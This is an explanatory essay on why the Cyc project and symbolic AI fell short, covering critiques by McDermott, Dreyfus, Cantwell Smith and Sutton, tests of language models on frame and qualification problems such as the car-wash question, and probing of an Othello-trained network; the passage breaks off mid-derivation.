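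### The case for Cyc

Cyc had paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped doctors find patients for studies. A doctor typed a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), picked the right interpretation from Cyc's suggestions, and got back a list with the reasoning behind it. Lenat said that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in answering were ones it already had. If he was right, this is the best evidence that a general knowledge base can be useful in a specialized field. However, the figure comes from Lenat, and it does not show that a smaller program without Cyc would have done worse. Some former employees suspected that such a program would have done nearly as well. Liu quotes one who described programmers coding answers by hand that Lenat thought Cyc had derived from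 general principles.

Lenat and Marcus mention another medical project, in which Cyc helped explain correlations between mutations and diseases. Given a mutation and a case of early osteoporosis, it looked for a chain of causes from the mutation to a nearby gene, to a protein, and on through about ten steps to bone loss. The chain usually predicted another effect along the way, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patient's records. This is a sensible use of a system whose individual steps are only usually true, because researchers can use the records to reject a bad chain.

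"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" (2023) mainly proposed combining Cyc with language models. The paper conceded that ChatGPT was faster than Cyc, better at conversation, and able to cover more subjects. But ChatGPT made errors that no person would make. It said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc could check a model's statements, supply it with billions of truths too obvious for anyone to have written down, and give a source for every step of an argument. The model could translate English into CycL, which would at last let Cyc learn by reading.

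That last idea needed work. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result amazed the Cyc team at first, but they then saw that it had the date touching the object. Models have improved so much since then that neither this mistake nor the one about Romeo is strong evidence about the models of 2026. The argument about sources has lasted better. Cyc can list every rule behind an answer and where it came from, in words that people chose, and a language model's internal numbers provide no such list.

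Lenat died in August 2023, a month after finishing the paper. When Liu wrote in 2025, Cycorp relied on commercial contracts that looked much like those of other companies selling expert systems and data integration, and there was no sign of Cyc learning by reading. The older ambition has survived outside the company. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource persists in AI. They name Cyc as the precedent and want a whole community to build the next such resource. Their co-authors include Michael Witbrock, a former Cycorp leader, Denny Vrandečić, who founded Wikidata, and Vladimir Lifschitz, the historian of the frame default.

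## Competing explanations of the failure

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues want a community to build the next Cyc, which makes sense only if Cyc fell short for reasons that a larger community could fix. Builders and critics of symbolic programs disagree about the reasons, and have blamed the quantity of knowledge, the logic, the lack of a body, the categories themselves, and the reliance on human labour where computation would do. The reason matters for learned models because a neural network does without facts typed in by hand and logical deduction, but still has to divide up the world somehow.

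### Too few facts

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about the subject. Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, had seen this in Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allowed 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut that to about 14.7 million, and two more sources of chemical knowledge cut it to about 1.1 million. When the builders added rules of thumb for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, only one arrangement remained. A computer with 43 million processors might have searched the original list quickly, but getting the rules from chemists was easier than building one.

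Lenat and Feigenbaum supposed that known methods of reasoning could produce intelligence if they had enough knowledge to work with. On this view, programs are brittle because they lack facts. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for example, might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles because it lacks the fact that only living things get diseases.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also estimated how many facts a machine would need. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, guessed that a person stores about four lasting items an hour from birth to adulthood, which makes 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours to age 21. Two other estimates also came to about a million concepts, and Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a machine could get by with 20 to 50 percent of them.

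They thought a program that knows little would learn too slowly to reach that point, so people would first have to write a large "seed" by hand, as in Lenat's 1985 plan. They also listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes that would not come true.

Language models have since proved that prediction wrong. They start with random weights instead of a hand-written seed and acquire broad knowledge from text. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a beginner learns slowly, since a model needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they did not expect slow learning to become practical. Their diagnosis of Cyc is harder to test, because each of Cyc's known mistakes, such as the melted statue, disappears once somebody adds the missing fact, and a defender can always say that Cyc needs more facts. Their 1987 estimate of a million concepts was more definite. Cyc's thirty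 million assertions are not directly comparable with that estimate, since each concept would need several assertions, but they are no longer obviously too few.

### Deduction as the wrong tool

Drew McDermott, who discovered the Yale shooting problem with Steve Hanks, was a prominent advocate of logic in AI until he abandoned that position in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). The paper attacks what he called the logicist plan, in which researchers first write down what people know, without deciding how a program will use it, and then rely largely on deduction to draw conclusions. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) quotes his complaint that "very few interesting inferences are deductions".

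One of his examples was an empty soda cup on a desk. You conclude that somebody drank the soda, but that doesn't follow, since somebody may have poured it down the sink. You can deduce that the cup is empty from the fact that somebody drank the soda, but here you started with the empty cup and picked the most likely cause.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed and added that nearly all valid deductions are a waste of time. From "the cup is on the table" one can infer that the cup is on the table or the moon is cheese, and logic permits endless conclusions of this kind. Which ones are worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes, so two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose". Doyle proposed treating reasoning as an activity in which an agent has good or bad reasons for each step, and default rules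 as preferences for making certain assumptions. Cyc's later history supports Doyle. Its general theorem prover became useless, and 1,100 special reasoners, each with built-in guidance on which steps to take, did the reasoning instead.

McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, wrote that he would stay with logic even if things were as gloomy as McDermott thought, "largely because that's what I know how to do". He added that McDermott had left the alternatives undefined and that no other approach had solved the problems either. "Difficulties with logic approach to AI", an unsigned note in McCarthy's files, gives a better reply, arguing that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully carry out as deductions, whether or not people make them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Mathematicians made the same step a deduction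 by working out the axioms, which took years, and working out axioms for the physics of everyday life might take as long.

A second unsigned note, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), concedes more. Within a model of a situation, checking a plan is much like proving a theorem. But somebody has to match the model to the world and decide that the match is good enough for the purpose, which also takes other kinds of reasoning. For example, you can find the height of a building by dropping a barometer off the roof, timing the fall, and using the formula s = ½gt². The formula gives the height, but you need common sense to choose the formula and decide which interval to time.

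The barometer also shows the limits of McDermott's explanation that deduction was the main problem. Cyc validly deduced that a statue survives when its bronze is melted, but it used a rule that wrongly treated a material and an object alike. A program that attached a probability to the same rule would have concluded that the statue probably survived. If McDermott were right, a network that does not deduce should avoid most of the problem, but a network can also fail to distinguish two things that behave differently.

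### Skills that nobody can state

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating common sense as a store of statements. In a passage that Provo quotes from *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that what people bring to everyday situations is mostly practical know-how, such as how to handle objects and get along with others, and only to a small extent a set of facts. For example, you can carry a full cup across a room without spilling it, but you may be unable to say how. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts acquire such skills through practice and cannot retrieve them as facts and rules. If so, better interviews would not have removed the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because experts had no rules to report for much of what they do.

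Other critics stressed that knowledge depends on social agreement. The sociologist Harry Collins pointed out that people turn a continuous world into symbols by agreeing that a certain mark is an "s" or a certain painting is a Rembrandt, and that they learn to agree by growing up in a culture. Lenat and Feigenbaum called their subject "consensus reality", but Alison Adam asked whose agreement Cyc recorded. One of its facts was that an American driver going less than five miles an hour over the limit is unlikely to get a speeding ticket. Adam objected that the driver's race, sex and age may affect the odds. The statement is therefore harder to agree on once people ask which drivers it describes.

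Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar position by building robots. From the mid-1980s, his group made robots that had no central description of the world. Each had several layers of control that connected sensors fairly directly to motors. A low layer kept the robot from hitting things, and a higher one made it wander. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. It did not store the positions of chairs, so if somebody moved one, Herbert steered around it without having to update anything. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. Relying on sensors instead of a stored model largely avoids the frame problem, but a robot that does this cannot plan around things it can't currently sense, such as a chair in the next room.

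The bodily part of this explanation implies that a model trained only on text will be good at what people write down and poor at what they only do. The objection to stored facts hardly applies to neural networks, because a network's weights are not a list of statements. A network can therefore acquire something like a skill that nobody has put into words. The social part is harder to apply, because text is a product of the cultures Collins had in mind, and a model trained on it absorbs many of their agreements and disagreements.

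### Dividing up the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist (not the Smith of the 2003 article on ontology), thought that contact with the physical world was important but not enough. Lucy Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his example of a computer that has to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it starts, someone swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the new one. It is physically connected to whatever is in the slot, but it cannot distinguish "the stick in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant. To do so, it would have to represent an object it is no longer touching, and to treat the representation as right or wrong depending on that object.

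In his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith blamed the failure of symbolic AI on its builders' assumption that the world consists of separate, well-defined objects of moderate size, with definite properties and unambiguous relations. The sentence On(cup1, table1) makes sense only if someone has already divided a scene into a cup, a table and a relation between them. He called this step "registration", by which he meant making sense of the world in terms of objects, properties and relations in a way that supports what one is trying to do. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as calling the division of the world into objects "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise" that a program can start from.

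Cantwell Smith's analogy was a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how small an outcrop you count, and no fact determines the cutoff. Philosophers usually call such cases vague. Cantwell Smith disliked the word because it suggests that the world is tidy and the description is defective. He thought the coastline has more detail than any list of islands can capture.

In his review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Elliott Hauser states the charge that symbolic programs were only registering the registrations of people. Such a program might recommend boiling an infected kidney, since boiling water kills bacteria. A builder who sees the mistake can add a rule about kidneys, but the program still has no access to the patient beyond the categories people gave it.

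Cantwell Smith had made part of this case in his 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that the meaning of a Cyc entry depends on the conversation or inference in which someone uses it and on their purpose, so no one can fix that meaning permanently when entering it. According to Provo, he suggested that Cyc's staff keep the English articles, which they threw away after encoding, and use the encoded versions as an index, like an improved library catalogue. This more modest system would preserve the articles' connotations and leave the interpreting to people. Search engines and Wikidata later developed in roughly that direction.

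Unlike McDermott's critique, Cantwell Smith's 2019 book explicitly discusses learned models. An image-recognition network finds weak statistical patterns among huge numbers of pixels, so its builder doesn't have to define the objects in advance. Cantwell Smith took its success as evidence that the world is as detailed as he had supposed. But he warned that people force this detail into one label or one credit score, which repeats the error of symbolic AI at the output. He was sceptical of "explainable AI" for the same reason, since an explanation in a few familiar concepts has to discard the detail that made the model work. This is the most worrying of the forecasts for anyone trying to translate a model's categories into human ones, because any short translation might be inaccurate.

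He also forecast that no existing or proposed kind of AI would achieve genuine intelligence. He called what computers do "reckoning", and reserved "judgment" for a system that knows its representations can be wrong, defers to the world when they are, and cares about the difference. It is hard to know what would refute this forecast. Mitchell, who accepts the distinction, counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning, so no list of impressive feats would refute the forecast. Keer liked the book but could not always tell whether it was describing a specific mechanism or using a placeholder for a future theory. The claim about registration does not depend on the one about caring, and it is much easier to test, because one can look for objects and relations inside a trained network.

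### More computation

Sutton's explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws on seventy years of AI research and has little to do with philosophy. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), found the same sequence in several fields. Researchers built their own understanding into a program, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a simpler method that used far more computation overtook the program.

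The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give computers an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that detected edges or cylinder-like shapes.

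Sutton attributed this recurring failure to timing. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, but a program full of special knowledge is often too complicated to benefit. Sutton concluded that builders should put in only methods that can discover the endless complexity of space, objects and other agents, rather than simple ideas about them.

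Lenat and Feigenbaum had anticipated two of these examples, beating all humans at chess and understanding speech in real time. They accepted that speed alone might be enough for such fixed targets, but thought it hopeless for open-ended tasks, because search time often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while a faster machine saves only a constant factor. Their argument is sound for blind search, but it doesn't apply to training a network, which uses each error to determine the direction in which to adjust every weight. The computation therefore goes into improving one model instead of trying out all possible ones.

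"The Bitter Lesson" is a better explanation of why other methods overtook Cyc than of why Cyc fell short of its own goals. Faster computers would not have revealed that a statue needs its shape. The builders of learned systems also kept contributing knowledge. As Sutton mentions, vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in a picture. Convolution is a hand-made assumption that a cup on the left looks like a cup on the right. It makes the network favor some of the patterns that fit its data over others. Any learner needs such a preference to choose green over grue. Language models also depend on people, through their training text. In Mitchell's phrase, they receive the world "on a silver platter". Text already has separate words for cups and tables, so its writers have done much of the registering.

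Sutton and Cantwell Smith agree that builders should not supply a system's objects, but they disagree about what is missing when the system falls short. Sutton would give it more computation to find its own categories. Cantwell Smith did not think a lack of computing power was the barrier, according to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*.

### Two hand-written ontologies that work

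Any explanation of why hand-written ontologies failed also has to allow for the ones that succeeded. Biologists rely on the Gene Ontology, which began in 1998 when the teams behind databases on the fruit fly, the mouse and baker's yeast agreed to describe genes in the same terms. It now has roughly 40,000 terms for what a gene's product does, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it contributes to. Suppose an experiment finds that 300 of an organism's 20,000 genes become active in a tumour. If 200 of the 20,000 have the Gene Ontology label "DNA repair", about three of the 300 should have it by chance. If thirty do, DNA repair probably has something to do with the tumour.

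SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, has more than 350,000 concepts for diseases, symptoms, procedures and body parts. It came from a 2002 merger of an American and a British vocabulary, and hospitals and clinics in dozens of countries use it. Many of its concepts have logical definitions. For example, given that viral pneumonia is a lung inflammation caused by a virus, a program can work out that it belongs under both pneumonia and viral infection, so a search for either will find patients who have it.

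The Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT both need permanent staff. Gene Ontology curators read research papers, attach terms to genes, and record the kind of evidence for each annotation. Biologists can request new terms, and editors retire bad ones but keep their identifiers so that old data still makes sense. SNOMED International, a non-profit that member countries fund, regularly releases new editions of SNOMED CT, and countries add their own extensions.

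Even trained curators can disagree about which term to apply. If a paper shows that a protein helps mend broken DNA, one curator might choose "DNA repair" and another might choose a narrower term for repairing that kind of break.

Such disagreements fit Cantwell Smith's explanation, since they mean sorting a case into categories takes work even when the categories are good and the sorters are professionals. But they are not strong evidence for it, because a large vocabulary contains many near-synonyms, and two coders who understand a case identically may pick different ones. Both ontologies can tolerate the disagreement because of how people use them. A few misfiled genes hardly change a count over hundreds, and a doctor who doubts a code can read the rest of the record. Cyc, by contrast, might carry one bad classification through a hundred steps of reasoning.

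Neither ontology has to describe a whole situation, and the users of each already shared most of its terms. A cell biologist knows what a mitochondrion is before opening the Gene Ontology. Cyc's builders had to invent categories for things nobody had needed to define, such as the difference between stuff and objects, and they had no existing profession to use or correct those categories. In both ontologies, a person who has seen the paper or the patient usually assigns the categories. Dreyfus would say that this person supplies the skill, and Cantwell Smith would say that the person has done the registering.

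The other explanations are weaker as general accounts. The Gene Ontology is useful with far fewer entries than Cyc, so a hand-written ontology can succeed without a large stock of knowledge, although Lenat and Feigenbaum could answer that they always expected narrow systems to do well with little. SNOMED CT shows that deduction works where definitions have no exceptions. Sutton's lesson holds for programs that solve a problem, but less clearly for vocabularies that people share. Learned models now predict what a protein does, but often in Gene Ontology terms, because biologists have to read the predictions.

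The difficulty of registration seems the best single explanation of the contrast with Cyc, because a narrow subject, a community with shared terms and human sorters can all make up for that difficulty. But McDermott and Doyle better explain why Cyc was slow, and Sutton better explains why researchers left.

### What to expect of learned models

Lenat and Feigenbaum, Cantwell Smith, and Sutton all made forecasts about systems that learn. The table lists what the other two explanations imply about such systems.

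| What went wrong | What to expect of a model that learns its categories | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People entered too few facts | It learns little until people supply a large starting stock | Broad knowledge learned without one |
| Deduction was the wrong tool | Most of the old difficulties go away with the logic | The same mistakes in a model that does not deduce |
| Common sense needs a body and a society | It handles what people write down better than what they only do | Reliable practical sense learned from text alone |
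| Dividing up the world is the hard part | It captures more detail, which people lose when they reduce it to a few labels | Short and accurate translations of its categories into human ones |
| Computation overtakes hand-entered knowledge | Its categories improve with more computation and have no simple description | Larger models level off while hand-built categories keep helping |

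## Language models on the frame and qualification problems

A language model learns its categories and doesn't have to prove its answers. If McDermott was right that deduction caused most of the trouble, language models should largely avoid the frame and qualification problems. They completely avoid one part of the frame problem, but the tests from 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging about the rest.

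### No axioms to write

A language model told that someone painted a red block blue and then moved it to the garden needs no frame axiom to say what colour the block is, because training has set its weights so that "blue" is a likely next word after a story like this. The logical frame problem therefore doesn't arise, and nobody has to list everything that could stop a boat from crossing a river. But a successor-state axiom guarantees the right colour after any number of moves, while a language model may get it wrong after the tenth.

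The problem of relevance is harder to dismiss. Fodor's robot had to pick the relevant facts out of an enormous store. A network has no list of facts to search, since its knowledge is spread across its weights. It also has a mechanism called attention for weighing the text in front of it. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer updates a word's vector with information from the other words, weighted by how relevant each one is in context. In Cyc's sentence about the horse in the barn, attention can let the vector for "its" draw more on "horse" than on "barn". But people leave most of what they know unsaid. A fact missing from the text has to come from the model's weights, and it may not affect the answer when it should.

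Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, argued that the frame problem was "no less serious" for neural networks than for symbolic programs. They took the problem to be about how people see the relevant consequences of an event. Some thought networks could do this easily, and one hope was that they could use "intrinsic" representations, whose own structure carries the consequences without separate rules. In a doll's house, for example, moving the toy table also moves the toy cup on it. Haselager and Van Rappard granted that a network's representations, which spread each item over many units, looked promising. But they doubted that such representations could hold large amounts of information with a complex structure, or that the small demonstrations of the time would scale up.

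The doubt about scale now looks weaker. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models reason reasonably well across a wide range of subjects, and that no AI system does so without extensive training on language. For example, GPT-4o correctly predicted that a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg would move towards the low side. Rothschild attributes this ability to the compactness of language. *War and Peace* takes up about as much storage as thirty seconds of a poor video call, because language records the facts people care about and omits the rest, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. If this is right, the people who wrote the training text did much of the sorting by relevance. But writers also omit what every reader already knows, the kind of knowledge Cyc's staff spent decades typing in.

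### Crates, trucks and blocks

*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested whether models can keep track of a changing situation, using three existing sets of questions about toy worlds. A typical question gives the position of every crate and truck, describes up to 19 actions, and asks whether certain statements are true afterwards. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. On questions about blocks with at most five actions, GPT-4o was right 89 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the task. On crates, trucks and hoists, it correctly answered 74 percent of the questions about the overall state.

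Wu and Liu's own method calls the model separately for each action. It supplies the current state and a plain-English description of what each action requires and does, and asks for the new state of every object. GPT-4o's score rose from 74 percent to 95, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini's fell from 82 percent to 66 on the same questions. The model must write out everything that did not change, which is the work Thielscher called the inferential frame problem. Each line is another chance to make a mistake, which may be why the smaller model did worse.

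Wu and Liu identified three old problems in the models' wrong answers. They linked some errors to the frame problem, in which a model changed the recorded state of an unrelated object or failed to change one that the action should have affected. Other errors were missed ramifications. For example, a model sometimes moved a block from the top of another to the table but did not record that the lower block was now clear. They linked a third group to the qualification problem, in which a model ignored the stated conditions for an action, or added conditions of its own and labeled a possible action impossible.

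Wu and Liu did not count the errors of each kind, and the resemblance to the frame and qualification problems may be superficial. When a model changes a block's colour by mistake, there is no missing frame axiom to supply. The link to the qualification problem is also loose, because the prompt listed the conditions. A model that invents extra ones is more like the annoying solver of the river-crossing puzzle, who adds conditions the puzzle doesn't mention.

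### The way to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested more directly whether models can judge relevance. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including that children are playing in the square, mimosa is in bloom, trains are late, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds a closed path near a café and a train trip to a museum.

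Oka ran 13 models five times each and had their answers scored out of 60 on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Nine small open models averaged between 0 and 28. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. A more basic weakness is that the prompt supplies a shortlist of ten facts, which Fodor's robot did not have. A model could do well on Oka's test and still fail when nobody has mentioned the fact that matters.

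### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question of that sort. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered "walk". The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly in repeated trials.

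A logic program could handle this with one rule, if somebody had typed it in:

```
∀x ∀s (At(x, carwash, s) → Clean(x, result(wash(x), s)))
```

The program has a rule that washing a thing at the car wash makes it clean. If the owner walks, only the owner's position changes, so by the law of inertia the car is still at home and the rule does not apply. If the owner drives, the car moves too, and the rule can apply. The rule does not include distance, so the program would reach the same answer at 50 metres or 50 kilometres.

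In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven models with public weights. They subtracted the log probability of "drive" from that of "walk", so a positive score means "walk" is more likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models averaged between +2.2 and +13.8, which corresponds to "walk" being between about nine and about a million times as likely as "drive".

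They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the score followed much the same curve as for the coffee shop, but was 2.0 to 10.1 lower, depending on the model, so the need for the car was just one consideration alongside distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coffee shop 100 metres away scores +6 and that needing the car subtracts 4. The car wash then scores +2, which favours walking. At two kilometres the coffee shop scores only +1, so the car wash scores −3, which favours driving. The six models switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

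The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the correct answer, which was to drive. But it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop ten metres away, so it took little to switch its answer to driving. A model can therefore get the right answer because of a general bias towards driving.

To detect such leanings, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ by only a word or two, but an unstated condition rules out the tempting choice in just one of them. In one pair, for example, the first question involves a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the second replaces it with a lamp. They asked ten models each question seven times. The table shows how often five of the models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the action that the unstated condition requires.

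| | When the condition applied | When it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The best models of early 2026 rarely missed a hidden condition, but they acted as if a condition applied when it didn't more often than people did. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed. The hardest conditions were still those that require some object to be present, like the one at the car wash. The ten models together got 73 percent of those right, against 92 percent or more for every other kind, and GPT-5.4 got 47 percent. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46 percent of the time on average. Developers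 have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

### Why a model says "walk"

A model that answers "walk" may lack the fact that a car must be at the car wash, have the fact but not use it, or misinterpret the question, perhaps as one about whether driving 50 metres is worth the fuel. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested and can succeed by relying on a shallow pattern.

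Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the wrong answers to the car wash question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 said to drive in all 100 trials with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. With the same prompt embedded in a long one written for a working product, it said to drive in 6 of 20 trials in one version and in none of 20 in another. The model was the same throughout, so it had the knowledge, and the surrounding text determined whether it used that knowledge.

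Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to show this on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that made them look like calculation problems. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognizing and refusing 54.8 percent of the requests, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 8.8 percent for the weakest model. The researchers selected requests that a model had already failed, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

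Many responses pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the same facts without the misleading framing. More than 90 percent of the answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. That is true of the cases they re-asked, but the models had already mentioned the problem in all of those cases. The test therefore does not show what Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four, knew about the 41 percent of requests that it carried out without any sign of noticing a problem.

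Misreading the question better explains an older set of failures. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked models how many sisters a girl's brother has. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice counts too. They changed only the numbers and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. When they asked instead how many girls there were, which requires the same sum, models did well on every version. The models could evidently handle family relationships and addition, but they failed to interpret the original question correctly.

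Later models did better on related puzzles, but not always because they reasoned better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the original puzzle, which was public before the model's release, but did much worse on a close variant that was not yet public. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 97 percent on a benchmark of competition mathematics but 59 percent on a version of the puzzle about friends.

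The car wash question might also be misleading, since asking whether to walk or drive suggests that both would work. But such questions did not mislead the human raters 96 percent of the time. The best explanation for the model's error seems to be that it has the relevant knowledge but does not use it, which is the relevance problem in a system with no stored sentences. Haselager and Van Rappard were right that networks would face this problem, but "no less serious" now looks too strong, because the best models notice nearly all the hidden conditions in the paired test without anyone having entered them by hand.

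### Brittle in different places

MYCIN could not detect a case outside its subject, but its builders could have stated that limit in one sentence. A language model accepts any sentence, so it avoids the brittleness that comes from missing terms. But its limits are too irregular to list in a user manual, because even within one subject it can answer the same question correctly or incorrectly depending on the distance to the car wash, the number of Alice's brothers, or how much other text is in the prompt.

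Sometimes the model does give a warning. GLM-5.1 complied with 44 percent of Wu and colleagues' impossible requests after recognizing the problem, so a careful reader would have had a chance to notice. Many other wrong answers look like right ones, and Nezhurina and colleagues found that models often defended wrong answers with confident and persuasive explanations. A model's explanation may be invented, whereas MYCIN displayed the rule it was actually using when a doctor typed WHY. Taking the most common of several answers does not help either, because on the hardest versions of the puzzle that answer was wrong.

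Telling a model to be careful can make it more likely to assume that a condition applies, whether or not it does. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, including one to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell when a condition applied, and the improvement was slight. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 act on absent conditions 31 percentage points more often. Wu and colleagues had more success with an instruction to check first whether a task is feasible, but all their requests were impossible, so a model that judged every task infeasible would also have scored well.

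A user can run a version of Li and colleagues' test by asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card and seeing whether the answer changes. But to choose that second question, the user must already know that the car is what matters. MYCIN relied on its users for the same kind of common sense.

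## What models trained on a board game and on planetary orbits learned

The car wash tests show what a model answers, but researchers have to guess which categories produced the answer. This is especially hard with a language model, because nobody has a complete description of the world its text is about. Some researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial worlds they can describe completely, such as a board game or a planet orbiting a star, and then looked for that description inside the network.

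### A board nobody described

Two people play Othello, one with black discs and the other with white, on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the middle. They take turns adding a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board, no colours and no hint that C4 lies next to B4. The network's only task was to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another network, trained without any games that open on C5 (a quarter of the possible games),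 had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property from a model's internal states. After each move, every layer of the Othello network holds 512 numbers. The researchers know what is on each square at that point, so they can train a probe to predict from those numbers whether a square such as E6 is empty, black or white, and then test it on other positions. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and picks the highest, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network.

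If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the internal states, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. The list of moves determines the board, so a large enough probe could in principle learn the rules of Othello and get every square right even if the network did not represent the board. Li and colleagues checked for this by probing an untrained network of the same design. Nonlinear probes got at least 25 percent of squares wrong on the untrained network, compared with 1.7 percent on the best layer of the trained one. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent even on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

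### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent in the best layer.

The new categories suit the network's task, which is to predict moves for both players in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) explains that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that sorts discs into "mine" and "theirs" can therefore apply one rule on every turn. If it sorted them into black and white, it would need to swap the colours in the rule after each move.

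A little algebra shows why the linear probe for colours failed. Let m be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of theirs, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe computes am + bt + c, and suppose a positive result is to mean black. It then needs weights that satisfy all four of these conditions:

```
Mine, Black's turn   (black):    a + b + c > 0
Theirs, White's turn (black):   −a − b + c > 0
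Mine, White's turn   (white):    a − b + c < 0
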